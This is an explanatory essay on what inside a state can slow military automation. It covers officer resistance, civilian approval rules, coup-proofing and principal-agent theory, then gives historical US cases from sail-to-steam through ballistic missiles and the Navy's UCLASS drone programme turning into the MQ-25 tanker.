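# Service cultures, coup-proofing and civilian control as brakes on military automation

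## What could slow military automation from within a state?

Military automation is the transfer of tasks from people in the armed forces to machines. It includes autopilots, missile guidance and software that proposes targets. Much of it is old, and by the early 1990s Israel already had the Harpy, a drone that could find and attack enemy radars by itself. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which can reportedly pick out and strike a target without an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes both. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated is usually called an autonomous weapon system.

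Explanations of why states acquire automated weapons mostly focus on rival states. But some people within a state also have reasons to go slowly, including pilots, commanders who would be blamed for a mistake, government lawyers, legislators, and rulers who worry about losing control of military force. A brake is anything inside a state that delays, limits or prevents handing military tasks to machines.

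### The competitive argument

The case that rivalry overwhelms all such brakes runs roughly like this:

1. Machines make some military decisions faster or more cheaply than people do.
2. A state that lets them do so gains an advantage over a rival that keeps people in those decisions.
3. No state can be sure that its rivals will hold back.
4. A state that holds back alone risks defeat, or having to give way under threat.
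5. So each state delegates, meaning that it lets a machine make a decision that a person made before, even if its leaders would rather that nobody did.

Two governments deciding whether to delegate to machines face a prisoner's dilemma if each would most like to be the only one that delegates, followed by neither delegating, both delegating, and only its rival delegating. Each then does better by delegating, whatever its rival does, so both end up with their third choice although both prefer the second. But if the machines are so unreliable that a government would rather see neither side delegate than be the only one to do it, it does better to abstain when its rival abstains.

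US officials have argued bluntly for speed. "If the human is in the loop, you will lose," Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, said in December 2023, as reported in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. Kendall allowed for people supervising the machine but expected anyone who tried to intervene to be too slow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a memorandum on AI strategy, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates to 9 January 2026. Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The pressure to automate may differ between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that automated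 nuclear decisions would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the most general version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states step by step, without machines suddenly seizing power, because the machine alternative is more competitive at each step. They describe the pressure on states cautiously, writing that countries relying on humans for defence "might find themselves at a significant disadvantage" against countries willing to give more power to AI. For the advantages of moving first, they cite earlier works and do not examine any weapons programme. Elsewhere they write more firmly that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".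 They also expect rules requiring human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

Even the argument that competition drives military automation leaves some room for brakes. Kulveit and colleagues summarise earlier work by Allan Dafoe, who holds that military and economic competition constrains outcomes on a large scale but leaves everyone free, for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. Much depends on how long that freedom lasts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) leaves less room, predicting that military leaders who compare people with AI will "inevitably conclude" that AI should replace the human operators. This prediction omits a stage, because leaders who reach that conclusion still need a service (an army, navy or air force, with its own budget, careers and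 traditions) to ask for the system, a legislature to pay for it, reviewers to approve it and units to use it as intended.

Hegseth evidently thinks people within the state can slow military automation. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* includes the line, "We will take a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress." A defence secretary would have little need to make this threat if competition had already removed such obstacles.

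### Three families of brake

Resistance inside the services has the most varied motives. Officers may want to protect careers, budgets or a way of fighting that gives their service its identity. They may also think that an automated system is bad at the job, or fear being held responsible for what it does. Outsiders may never see their resistance, which can come early, when a service sets the requirements and budget request for a new aircraft, or late, when a unit receives the system and leaves many of its functions switched off.

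Accountability is the main motive for legal and political control by civilians. "You don't enforce laws against machines; you enforce them against people," Air Force Secretary Kendall told a defence forum, according to Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023). Civilians also want to keep decisions about force in their own hands. They slow automation mostly at fixed approval points. For certain autonomous weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve the system before formal development and again before fielding, and the defence secretary must notify Congress of changes to the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Legislators can also add rules. A US Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate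 Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law. Civilians can also loosen controls. A White House memorandum of the same year told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, as part of an effort to speed up the use of AI in war.

Rulers who fear losing control over force could also slow automation. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, Feaver (1996) treats the basic problem of civilian control as reconciling a strong military with obedience to civilians. A ruler without secure institutions may need to solve that problem to survive. Such a ruler decides which units receive the machines, who can activate them, and who can countermand the order.

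Coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to make it harder for their own forces to overthrow them, could favour automation or impede it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human armed forces restrain a government because they can refuse orders, overthrow it, or stand aside while somebody else does, whereas AI systems, "if successfully controlled, do not form independent power bases". A ruler who distrusts the generals might therefore welcome machines. But the same ruler might worry about who controls them, since an officer or engineer with access to a large automated force would need fewer accomplices than a plotter who has to persuade several regiments.

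### No crew, automatic functions, delegated targets

Discussions of military automation often conflate three changes: removing the crew from a vehicle, automating a function such as navigation, and letting a machine choose targets. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which human operators first command drone fleets remotely, and almost all control then passes to AI as it gets better at handling large groups. That sequence is possible, but someone has to authorise each step, and people who object to one step may be happy with another.

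Removing the crew from an aircraft does not necessarily hand its decisions to software, since a person on the ground could in principle steer it throughout. The FQ-44, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, is one of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft that the US Air Force is developing. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, October 2026) describes a fighter pilot acting as an airborne "quarterback" and giving the jet high-level directives. This leaves much of the detailed flying to software, so here the Air Force has automated a function as well as removing the crew.

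The choice of target is a separate matter. The test version of the jet, the YFQ-44A, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile for the first time in July 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). If a person picks the target before such a launch, the machine carries out a human choice, even though the missile steers itself for part of the way. Pentagon policy counts such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator has selected their targets, the Congressional Research Service explains. If the software picked the target and fired without waiting for anyone, the same jet and missile would be an autonomous weapon system. The launch alone does not show which of these happened, and neither does the test in which a sister aircraft fired at a simulated target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

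Aircraft can be automated with people still aboard. PBS's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* describes how Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of an experimental F-16 while AI flew it through a mock dogfight. Systems can also have wide authority without being lethal. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) distinguishes how far a system takes part in killing from how much decision-making people hand to it. Software that orders spare parts unsupervised scores high only on the second measure.

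Pilots who accept crewless aircraft may still resist automated targeting, and the reverse is also possible. An F-22 pilot who directs an FQ-44 still flies and gains a wingman, so the pilot has little reason to oppose crewless aircraft. The same pilot has good reason to oppose software that chooses targets, because it would take over the part of the job that remains. Another pilot might detest crewless jets but welcome increasingly automatic missiles, which make a crewed fighter deadlier. In the infantry, where nobody's status depends on flying, soldiers can object directly to delegating decisions to machines. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos 2026) starts from a Ranger platoon's 2009 firefight in Afghanistan and argues for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons.

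Mixed feelings about automation are also common. Fortune (2024) reported that test pilots working on the AI-flown F-16 knew they might be training their replacements, but would not want to meet an enemy's AI-controlled aircraft unless the United States had its own. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reported that Kendall, who was firm about human accountability in 2023, said in 2026 to "let the AI do it" once people can be confident that it does a better job of deciding whom to kill. Officers' dislike of drones is therefore weak evidence that they will keep people in charge of targeting.

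### The minister and the general

Subordinates can slow down a policy that their superiors have already chosen. Political scientists usually explain this with the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to do what you want. In *Armed Servants*, Peter Feaver built a theory of civil-military relations on this problem, with civilians as the principal and the military as the agent.

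A minister might order an air force general to field crewless combat aircraft within three years. After two years, the general might report that the software needs another round of tests. Unlike the general, the minister would not know whether this was true or a way of protecting the crewed fighter squadrons in which the general had made a career.

In a stripped-down version of the problem, the general stalls when

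*b > p × c*

where *b* is what the delay is worth to the general, *p* the chance that the minister finds out, and *c* the cost of the punishment that follows. Take arbitrary units, with a delay worth 10 and a punishment costing 30. If the minister has a one-in-five chance of detecting the stalling, the general expects to lose 6 and stalls. If outside engineers raise that chance to one in two, the expected loss is 15 and the general complies. But engineers cost money and the minister's attention, and the dearer the monitoring, the less of it there is likely to be. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, which summarises Feaver's theory, lists foot-dragging and damaging leaks to the press alongside open disobedience as forms of what the theory calls shirking.

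The inequality leaves out a drawback of punishment. A minister cannot tell an honest warning from a self-interested delay, so one who punishes every report of trouble will soon stop receiving reports. Hegseth's speech listed test and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks". That may expose stalling, but it may also deter people who know that a weapon does not work from saying so.

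*Principled Agents* (2017) adds service culture to the odds of getting caught as an influence on officers' behaviour. This would help to explain why two services facing the same minister and the same penalties might behave differently. The number of principals also matters. In the United States, both the president and Congress have authority over the armed forces, so a general who loses an argument with one may find an ally in the other. Harnly's *More Isn't Always Better* studies such divided control, with the proposed retirement of the A-10 attack aircraft as one case.

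External threat may shift the balance of power between minister and general. *Agency Theory* outlines Michael Desch's thesis that civilian control is weakest when the external threat is lowest. If Desch is right, generals can stall automation most easily when the threat is low, and would be less able to do so as competitive pressure grows.

### Who buys and who commands

Much of an American officer's ability to delay automation comes from how the armed forces divide their work. The services recruit and train people and buy most equipment. Combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function, direct the forces that the services supply. Congress votes the money, largely in response to requests the services draw up. A commander in the Pacific who wants thousands of cheap drones therefore depends on a service that may prefer ships or fighters. That service can hold back the drones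 without disobeying anyone by giving them low priority.

Careers work in a similar way. If a service has no career field for robotics, an ambitious officer will specialise in something else.

Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to change this arrangement. It would be the twelfth combatant command, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*, but would have "service-like authorities" that most such commands lack. A memorandum of 30 November 2026 set deadlines for directing the services on robotics careers and for consulting Congress on the command's powers, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A new combatant command needs authorisation in statute, so the defence secretary has to go through Congress. Under the memorandum, if legislation does not come, the secretary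 "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### Four possible outcomes

A brake can have four effects, and one programme may show several of them:

- It prevents automation when the state never gives the machine the task.
- It delays automation when the machine gets the same task later than it otherwise would have.
- It dilutes automation when the machine enters use with a smaller role or less authority than its design allows.
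- It changes who holds authority when the machine's role stays the same but a different person or organisation decides how to use it.

Prevention and delay look identical until someone revives the programme, and identifying either requires judging what would have happened without the brake. Cost and technical failure also hold weapons back, so a slow programme does not prove that anyone resisted it. Just Security notes that restrictive policies often stem from real technical limits, including the danger that a weapon will attack something its operators never intended.

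Dilution is the easiest of the four to reverse. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission autonomously, but an operator must still approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Just Security attributes this restraint to system design and standard operating procedure. Where procedure is the only restraint, a new order could remove it and no new weapon would be needed.

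A change in who holds authority over a machine is easy to miss, because the machine does as much as before. Suppose the Air Force could have its crewless jets take orders from either a ground station or a fighter pilot in the air, and pilots secured the second arrangement. The software would have the same freedom either way, but the pilots would have kept command of the formation.

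## Did resistance inside armed forces stop earlier technologies or only delay them?

Disputes over older military technologies are settled, so the effects of resistance are easier to judge. In five well-known American cases, from ocean-going steamships to ballistic missiles, the armed forces adopted the technology despite resistance from some officers, who probably delayed it by at most about five years each time. But historians know these cases well partly because the technologies were adopted, so they are a poor guide to how often resistance succeeds.

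### Why services change

Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed services left to themselves tend to stagnate. Officers prefer familiar routines and guard their independence, so major change usually comes when civilians see a growing foreign threat and intervene. According to Small Wars Journal, Posen expected civilians to work through "mavericks", officers who already agree that change is necessary, because civilians lack the knowledge to write military doctrine themselves. On this theory, resistance can last for decades in quiet times and then end within a few years. This fits Michael Desch's view that civilian control is weakest when the external threat is low.

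Stephen Rosen gave more credit to senior officers in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He argued that respected senior officers have the standing that mavericks usually lack, and can change a service if they win support for "a new theory of victory" (quoted in Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies*, 2017) and open a promotion path for younger officers who practise it. Those younger officers need time to reach high rank, so Rosen's theory predicts that change takes roughly a generation, even if civilians want it sooner.

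Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) treats an armed service's culture as the main explanation for its choices. In 1928 French politicians cut conscription to one year. French officers believed that men with so little training could only defend, so they planned for a defensive war. Officers with other beliefs might have responded to the same law by building an attacking force around their professional soldiers. Kier's theory predicts that services with different cultures will choose differently under the same pressure, but it gives little guidance on how long they will take.

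Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory can explain slow adoption without resistance. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state must be able to pay for an innovation and to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Rich states may quickly adopt an expensive weapon that fits existing units, but be slow to adopt a cheap one that forces a service to reorganise. Some delays that look like obstruction may therefore be the time a service needs to find money and retrain people.

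### Counting the years

The gap between a technology's first appearance and its adoption overstates the effect of resistance, because engineers need some of that time to make the technology work. Comparison with foreign services gives a rough upper limit on the delay caused by resistance. If the US Navy adopted a device twelve years after it became available, and the quickest foreign navy took nine, resistance probably delayed the US Navy by no more than three years. That limit is too low if resistance also slowed the foreign navy. The estimates in the last column start from such comparisons and allow for differences in money and geography. They are judgements, and others could reasonably differ by a few years.

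| Technology | Available | Main resistance | Adopted | Delay due to resisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-going steam warships, US Navy | 1868 | 1869–1881 | 1883, with sails as well | Up to 5 years |
| Continuous-aim gunfire, US Navy | 1898 | 1900–1902 | 1905 | About 2 years |
| Tanks in their own force, US Army | 1916 | 1920–1940 | 1940 | Up to 5 years |
| The carrier as the main warship, US Navy | 1922 | 1920s and 1930s | 1942 | 0–2 years |
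| Intercontinental ballistic missile, US Air Force | 1946 (first project) | 1947–1954 | 1959 | 1–3 years |

### Sail and steam

Robert Fulton designed *Demologos*, the first steam warship in any navy, to defend New York harbour in the War of 1812. Congress authorised three similar vessels in 1816. According to American Heritage's *Inventing a Modern Navy* (2026), officers did not know what to do with such a ship in peacetime and did nothing until the navy secretary demanded action almost 20 years later.

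Many early steam projects deserved suspicion. One lieutenant thought that a horizontal paddle wheel under the hull would drive a ship well, but the Navy tried the design on three vessels over six years and found that it did not. On the *San Jacinto*, a board set the propeller 20 inches off the centre line to avoid cutting a large hole in the sternpost, although the Navy's chief engineer objected.

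The USS *Wampanoag*, however, worked. Benjamin Isherwood, by then the Navy's engineer-in-chief, designed it during the Civil War to destroy British merchant shipping if the United States and Britain went to war, and gave it a narrow hull that suited engines better than sails. On trials in February 1868 it averaged 16.6 knots for 38 hours and peaked at 17.75, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Wampanoag I (ScFr)*. Its top speed was three knots higher than any then known at sea, according to a U.S. Naval Institute account.

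A year later a board under Admiral Goldsborough condemned the design. It objected to the hull, the sail rig, the coal bunkers and the weight of the machinery, and recommended removing part of the gearing to make room for a mast. It also urged "consulting, instead of ignoring, experienced naval minds", a criticism of Isherwood, who had won approval for the hull over the protests of other bureaus. The Navy ordered four of the eight boilers removed, and the ship saw very little service afterwards. Later regulations required captains to use steam only when "absolutely necessary" and to enter their reasons in the log in red ink.

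The board had reasonable grounds for its verdict. Coal was expensive, and the United States had no coaling stations in the Far East, where its commerce most needed protection. A cruiser that ran out of coal there would have been useless without a proper set of sails. According to the Naval Institute's account, these grounds were valid, but animosity towards Isherwood may well have affected the verdict too.

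Civilian intervention did not reliably help. E. N. Dickerson, a civilian engineer with a mistaken theory of how steam expands, used influence in Congress to win the contract for the *Idaho*, a sister ship of the *Wampanoag*. The contract specified a speed of 15 knots, but the ship never exceeded 8.27 in trials.

A foreign crisis did not bring rapid change either, although Posen's theory suggests it should have. In 1873 Spanish colonial authorities executed 53 people from the *Virginius*, an American ship running guns to Cuban rebels. The US fleet gathered at Key West in a show of force, and Commodore Foxhall Parker complained in print that it moved at four and a half knots. Congress did not authorise the first steel warships until 1883, and these had sails as well as engines.

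Britain commissioned HMS *Devastation*, an ocean-going battleship without sails, in 1873. The US Navy was therefore at least ten years behind, but Britain had more money for warships and coaling stations across its empire. Horowitz's theory explains much of this gap, and officers' attachment to sail explains perhaps half at most.

### Sims and the gunners

Before 1898 a naval gunner set the barrel for the estimated range and waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. Percy Scott, a British captain, changed the gearing so that the gunner could move the gun against the roll and keep it on the target. He also remounted the telescopic sight so that it no longer recoiled into the gunner's eye. Morison (1950) reports that in 1899 five American ships fired for five minutes each at a hulk 1,600 yards away and made two hits in total, both on its sails. Six years later a single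 gunner scored 15 hits in one minute at the same range.

William Sims, a junior US Navy officer, learned continuous aiming from Scott in 1900 and sent Washington 13 reports on it over two years. Officials filed the first ones and forgot them. Sims then circulated copies among other officers, which forced the Bureau of Ordnance to respond. Its chief answered that American equipment was as good as British equipment, that any fault lay with the crews, and that continuous aiming was impossible. In the bureau's experiments, five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough, but the tests were run on solid ground. At sea, a gun's inertia helps to hold it steady while the ship rolls beneath it, so the crew has much less work to do.

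Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him back from China late in 1902 and made him inspector of target practice. By 1905 the method was standard in the US Navy, according to Engines of Our Ingenuity.

Sims had help from a senior officer and was not the Navy's only reformer. According to War on the Rocks, Admiral Remey, the commander of the Asiatic Fleet, made sure that Sims's papers reached Washington. *Laying the Groundwork for Sims* (Blackley, 2023) identifies Albert Niblack, another reforming officer, as the Navy's first inspector of target practice.

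The bureau's resistance delayed the change by about two years. The Americans did not fall behind, because the Royal Navy did not make Scott its own inspector of target practice until 1905. Posen's theory correctly predicts that a civilian would work through a maverick officer, but it expects this when a country faces a great threat, and the United States faced none at the time. It had just beaten Spain with its old gunnery methods, although only 121 of 9,500 shots had hit.

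Morison explains the refusals by treating the Navy as a society built around its weapons, whose members sense that a new weapon will rearrange their lives. They were right in this case, since gunnery officers had been minor figures but after 1903 became some of the most powerful people on a ship and did better in promotions. This is the career path that Rosen's theory requires, although it came after the reform and a president had to force the change.

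### Horses and tanks

The British army first used tanks in September 1916, and about a third of the 49 available for the attack broke down or got stuck before reaching the start line. That evidence could not reasonably have justified scrapping the cavalry. The US Army formed a Tank Corps during the war, but in 1920 Congress abolished it and gave the tanks to the infantry, whose leaders wanted machines to accompany men on foot. The cavalry got round the law in the 1930s by calling its own light tanks "combat cars".

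John Herr, who became chief of cavalry in 1938, would accept mechanised units in addition to horse regiments but would not give up horse regiments to create them. In a small army with few spare soldiers, that amounted to a refusal. Kier's theory fits Herr well, but other cavalrymen drew different conclusions from the same traditions. Adna Chaffee, for example, spent much of the 1930s building the mechanised units that Herr wanted to limit.

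The German victories of May 1940 ended the argument. That month Chaffee and other officers met in Louisiana, without the chiefs of infantry and cavalry, and agreed to press for a separate armoured force. The War Department created one in July. A foreign threat broke the deadlock, as Posen would expect, but soldiers rather than civilians did most of the intervening. Germany had formed its first panzer divisions in 1935, so the US Army was about five years behind. Congress had kept the Army very short of money, so Herr and his allies can hardly have caused the whole delay.

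### Battleships and aircraft carriers

Battleship officers wanted aircraft early. In February 1919 the battleship *Texas* fired at long range while an aircraft spotted where its shells fell. One officer estimated that this made the firing up to 200 per cent more effective, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Implications of the System*. The Navy limited the technology's effect by adopting aircraft as spotters for its guns, which made the battleship more valuable. William McBride, whose history FitzSimonds (2002) reviewed in *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945*, argues that senior naval leaders generally resist technologies that threaten the current capital ship (the type around which the fleet is organised) because power would pass to people with different skills.

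Admiral William Moffett, who ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 to 1933, got round this problem much as Rosen recommends. Moffett had commanded a battleship and could argue for aviation without seeming hostile to the fleet. In 1926 Congress reserved the command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation, which gave fliers a route to a major command and then to admiral. Civilians wrote that law, so Rosen's mechanism depended partly on help from outside the Navy.

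Carrier aircraft needed much of the intervening time to develop. When the Navy commissioned its first carrier, the *Langley*, in 1922, they were too weak to sink a moving battleship reliably, and stronger aircraft arrived only in the 1930s. In July 1940, 17 months before Pearl Harbor, Congress authorised 18 carriers and only seven battleships. Japan did not group its large carriers into a single striking fleet until April 1941. Falzarano (2004), in *Air Force Organizational Adoption of Remotely Piloted Vehicles*, dates the decisive proof of naval airpower to the Battle of Midway in 1942. The battleship admirals may have kept carriers in a secondary role for a year or two longer than necessary, but the Navy still had carriers when it needed them.

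### Bombers and missiles

Bomber commanders dominated the US Air Force when it became a separate service in 1947. Its predecessor, the Army Air Forces, had begun a long-range ballistic missile project in 1946 and cancelled it in July 1947 to save money. Bombers kept their funding, and so did cruise missiles, which fly much like aircraft.

The Air Force slowed the development of the ballistic missile without forbidding it. When it returned to the idea in 1951, with a project called Atlas, it gave the work low priority and set severe requirements. The missile had to carry a very heavy warhead across an ocean and land within about 1,500 feet of its target. These requirements were defensible at first, because atomic warheads were heavy and engineers did not yet know how to keep one from burning up as it fell back through the atmosphere. By 1953, hydrogen bomb research indicated that lighter warheads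 could produce far larger explosions. A missile could then be smaller and still destroy its target if it missed by miles, but the Air Force did not change the requirements.

Trevor Gardner, a civilian assistant to the air force secretary, asked a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann to reassess the Atlas missile programme. In February 1954 the committee recommended looser requirements and much faster development. The Air Force gave the work to a new office in California under General Bernard Schriever. President Eisenhower made the programme a top national priority in 1955, and the first Atlas went on alert in 1959.

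Of the five cases, this one fits Posen's argument best, because civilians who feared the Soviet Union intervened and found a willing officer. Competition with the Army and Navy, which had their own missile plans, probably helped too; Griffin lists rivalry between services as a separate school of explanation. Soviet engineers flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, about 15 months before Atlas first flew its full range, and a less reluctant Air Force might have flown one first. The bomber commanders also kept their bombers, which must have made the missile easier to accept. Falzarano treats the missile as a precedent for the Air Force's adoption of remotely piloted aircraft, but those aircraft compete more directly for pilots' work.

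### When the resisters were right

All five technologies eventually proved their worth, which makes the people who doubted them look more foolish than they were. Officers in peacetime have to guess whether an innovation will work, because only combat can settle the question, as Military Strategy Magazine points out. By then the service may have disposed of whatever the innovation replaced.

The US Army guessed badly in 1956, when it began reorganising its infantry divisions for nuclear war. Each "Pentomic" division had five battle groups in place of its regiments, spread out so that one atomic bomb could not destroy them all. Division commanders struggled to direct so many scattered units, and the groups lacked staying power in a conventional fight. RAND's *The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century* dates the Pentomic era to 1956–1960, after which the Army reorganised again. If a general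 had managed to delay the first reorganisation for five years, the Army would have avoided both.

British tank enthusiasts did more damage. Between the wars, the British army formed armoured brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. The brigades fared poorly in North Africa in 1941 and 1942 against German forces that had mechanised all three arms together. War Room (2026) draws on Kendrick Kuo's study of this case to argue that innovation can make an army worse. In *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, Kuo (2021) thinks such mistakes are most likely when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink, and its leaders gamble on a new capability and strip older ones to pay for it. Kuo's dissertation (2022) adds that what a service loses by innovating may matter as much as what it gains.

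This makes it harder to judge resistance by how long it delayed a technology. Two years of obstruction by the Bureau of Ordnance needlessly left American gunners shooting badly, but a similar delay in the British army might have kept its tanks, infantry and artillery together.

### The missing failures

Scholars of military innovation mostly study innovations that succeeded. Kuo cites a 2006 review by Adam Grissom, which found that few would count a counterproductive policy as an innovation. Rosen looked for clear cases of bad innovation in the US armed forces and reported finding none, although Andrew Bacevich had published a book on the Pentomic divisions five years earlier.

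Historians who start from the weapons that armed forces now use will miss successful resistance. Suppose that officers resist 20 technologies, delaying ten and stopping the other ten. These historians will find only the ten that officers delayed, and may conclude that resistance never stops a technology, even though it stopped half of them.

Searching archives for abandoned projects would not be enough to correct this, since many of them would have failed without any opposition. Better evidence of prevention would be a weapon that worked well for one state but that officers permanently kept out of a similar state with the money and people to copy it. Historians would have to choose their cases by what was available at a given date, before looking at what happened next.

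The answer also depends on whether one counts technologies or projects. The board of 1869 only delayed steam propulsion, but it ended the *Wampanoag*'s career as a fast cruiser. No other American naval vessel equalled its speed until the *Charleston*, about two decades later. Resistance probably stopped many more individual ships, aircraft and missiles than famous technologies.

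## Why did the US Navy's carrier combat drone become a tanker?

In the early 2000s the US Navy and Air Force planned a stealthy uncrewed jet that would attack targets deep inside defended territory. The Navy landed a demonstrator on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but the aircraft it eventually ordered, the MQ-25 Stingray, is a tanker for crewed fighters. The public record points mainly to tight budgets and a long dispute over what the aircraft was for. Critics blame naval aviators for protecting their own role. The evidence for that is weaker, though pilots' preferences may well have influenced how the Navy settled both the budget and the dispute.

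### The drone helicopter

The Navy had already bought an armed drone in large numbers and given it up. By 1955 a destroyer's sonar could detect submarines about 8,000 yards away, but the ship had no accurate weapon with that range. The QH-50 DASH, a small remote-controlled helicopter, could carry two torpedoes or a nuclear depth charge to the submarine. *Innovation From the Sea* (Marzluff, 2016) credits the programme to Admiral Arleigh Burke, a destroyer officer who headed the Navy from 1955 to 1961. The Navy bought 746 of the drones, which Burke rushed into service after three years of development instead of seven, with a control system designed for target drones in the 1940s.

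Many of the Navy's DASH drone helicopters crashed, and each crash set off an aviation accident investigation, so destroyer captains became reluctant to fly them. In June 1966 the admiral responsible for naval aviation told senators that the Navy should use crewed helicopters instead, because "in robots, you can't build judgment". That December Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused $31 million to repair the drones, citing high losses and poor performance, and the Navy had removed DASH from its ships by 1971.

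Marzluff blames the Navy's slow progress with drones mainly on quarrels between its communities and on weak support for the technology. But these causes are hard to separate from technical failure. An aviator argued for the crewed alternative to DASH, for example, but the DASH drones were also unreliable.

### From J-UCAS to the X-47B

In 1999 the Navy began studying an uncrewed carrier jet with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology. The jet would scout defended airspace and find targets for crewed attack aircraft. The Air Force had its own combat drone project with DARPA, and at the end of 2002 the defense secretary's office ordered the services to merge the two. The resulting Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme (J-UCAS) was much more ambitious. Its aircraft would bomb targets, jam radars and attack air defences in "deep, denied enemy territory", according to the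 Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015).

J-UCAS lasted about three years. It lost more than $1 billion in funding in early 2004, and the Pentagon ended it in a 2006 strategy review. The Air Force turned to a new bomber. Under the review, the Navy had to develop a longer-range carrier drone that could be refueled in flight.

A Boeing employee later gave another reason for the break-up, saying that the company's X-45 drone had promised to be too good and would have disrupted efforts to sell the F-22 and F-35 crewed fighters. *Winged Luddites* (Spataro, Phillips-Levine and Tenbusch, 2022) quotes this remark as evidence that the armed forces sacrificed drones to protect crewed aircraft. The remark is unusually direct, but it comes from an unnamed employee of the company that lost the work, and it concerns the Air Force's withdrawal more than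 the Navy's actions.

The Navy's part of the project survived. In 2007 the Navy hired Northrop Grumman to build the X-47B, a demonstrator to test whether a drone could operate from a carrier. The X-47B first flew in 2011 and first landed on a carrier in July 2013. After more trials at sea in 2014, it refuelled autonomously in flight in 2015. Defense News' *US Navy's Unmanned Jet Could Be a Tanker* (2016) points out that it took fuel from another aircraft, and the trials did not test it as a tanker.

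The demonstration cost more than $1.4 billion. It automated carrier landing, one of the skills naval aviators are proudest of, but did not test whether the drone could survive modern air defences or decide what to attack.

### Surveillance or strike?

The Navy planned to use this experience to build a working aircraft, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS). In June 2011 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that approves requirements for new weapons, endorsed an aircraft that could survive in heavily defended airspace and strike precisely.

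In December 2012 the council reversed much of this. It now favoured surveillance over undefended areas and made affordability the first priority. The aircraft needed for one continuous surveillance orbit could cost no more than $150 million in total. An orbit would take two aircraft, so each could cost about $75 million, according to Wickert's *Innovation Lost*, a 2016 National Defense University paper. Wickert also reports that the Navy sought the change and that the weapons load fell from about 6,000 pounds to 1,000.

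Requirements rose between 1999 and 2003 and later fell:

| Programme | Main tasks | Airspace | Range, endurance or payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy study, 1999 | Scouting for crewed attack aircraft | Defended | No strike role |
| J-UCAS, 2003 | Strike, jamming, surveillance, attacks on air defences | Deep inside enemy territory | Boeing's X-45C design had a combat radius of over 1,300 nautical miles and a weapons load like an F-35's |
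| Navy successor to J-UCAS, 2006 | Surveillance, strike, attacks on air defences | Heavily defended | Longer range, with refuelling in flight |
| UCLASS, 2011 | Surveillance and strike | Heavily defended | About 6,000 pounds of weapons |
| UCLASS, revised 2012–2014 | Surveillance and light strike | Undefended or lightly defended | 14 hours without refuelling, about 1,000 pounds of weapons |
| MQ-25, 2016–2017 | Refuelling and some surveillance | Undefended | A set amount of fuel delivered at a set distance from the ship, no weapons at first |

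The 14-hour endurance requirement strongly shaped the design. A carrier usually launches and lands aircraft for about 12 hours a day, so a drone that could fly for 14 hours could keep watch overnight while the deck was closed. Robert Martinage, a former deputy under secretary of the Navy, described the trade-off at a July 2014 hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) Requirements Assessment* (2015). With existing engines, an aircraft small enough for a carrier could stay up that long only if its designers changed its shape and propulsion in ways that made it easier for radar to detect and left less room for weapons. Later versions could not regain the lost stealth or weapons space.

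Martinage instead wanted an aircraft that could fly a long way, get through air defences and attack, because anti-ship missiles might force carriers to stay 1,000 miles or more from an enemy's territory. Other drones could already watch the sea around a fleet.

Navy leaders replied that they would field a simpler aircraft first and improve it later. Navy Secretary Ray Mabus still described the eventual goal as an autonomous aircraft that could strike in defended airspace. But if Martinage was right about the engineering, reaching that goal would have required a new aircraft, so an order to upgrade the simpler one would not have been enough.

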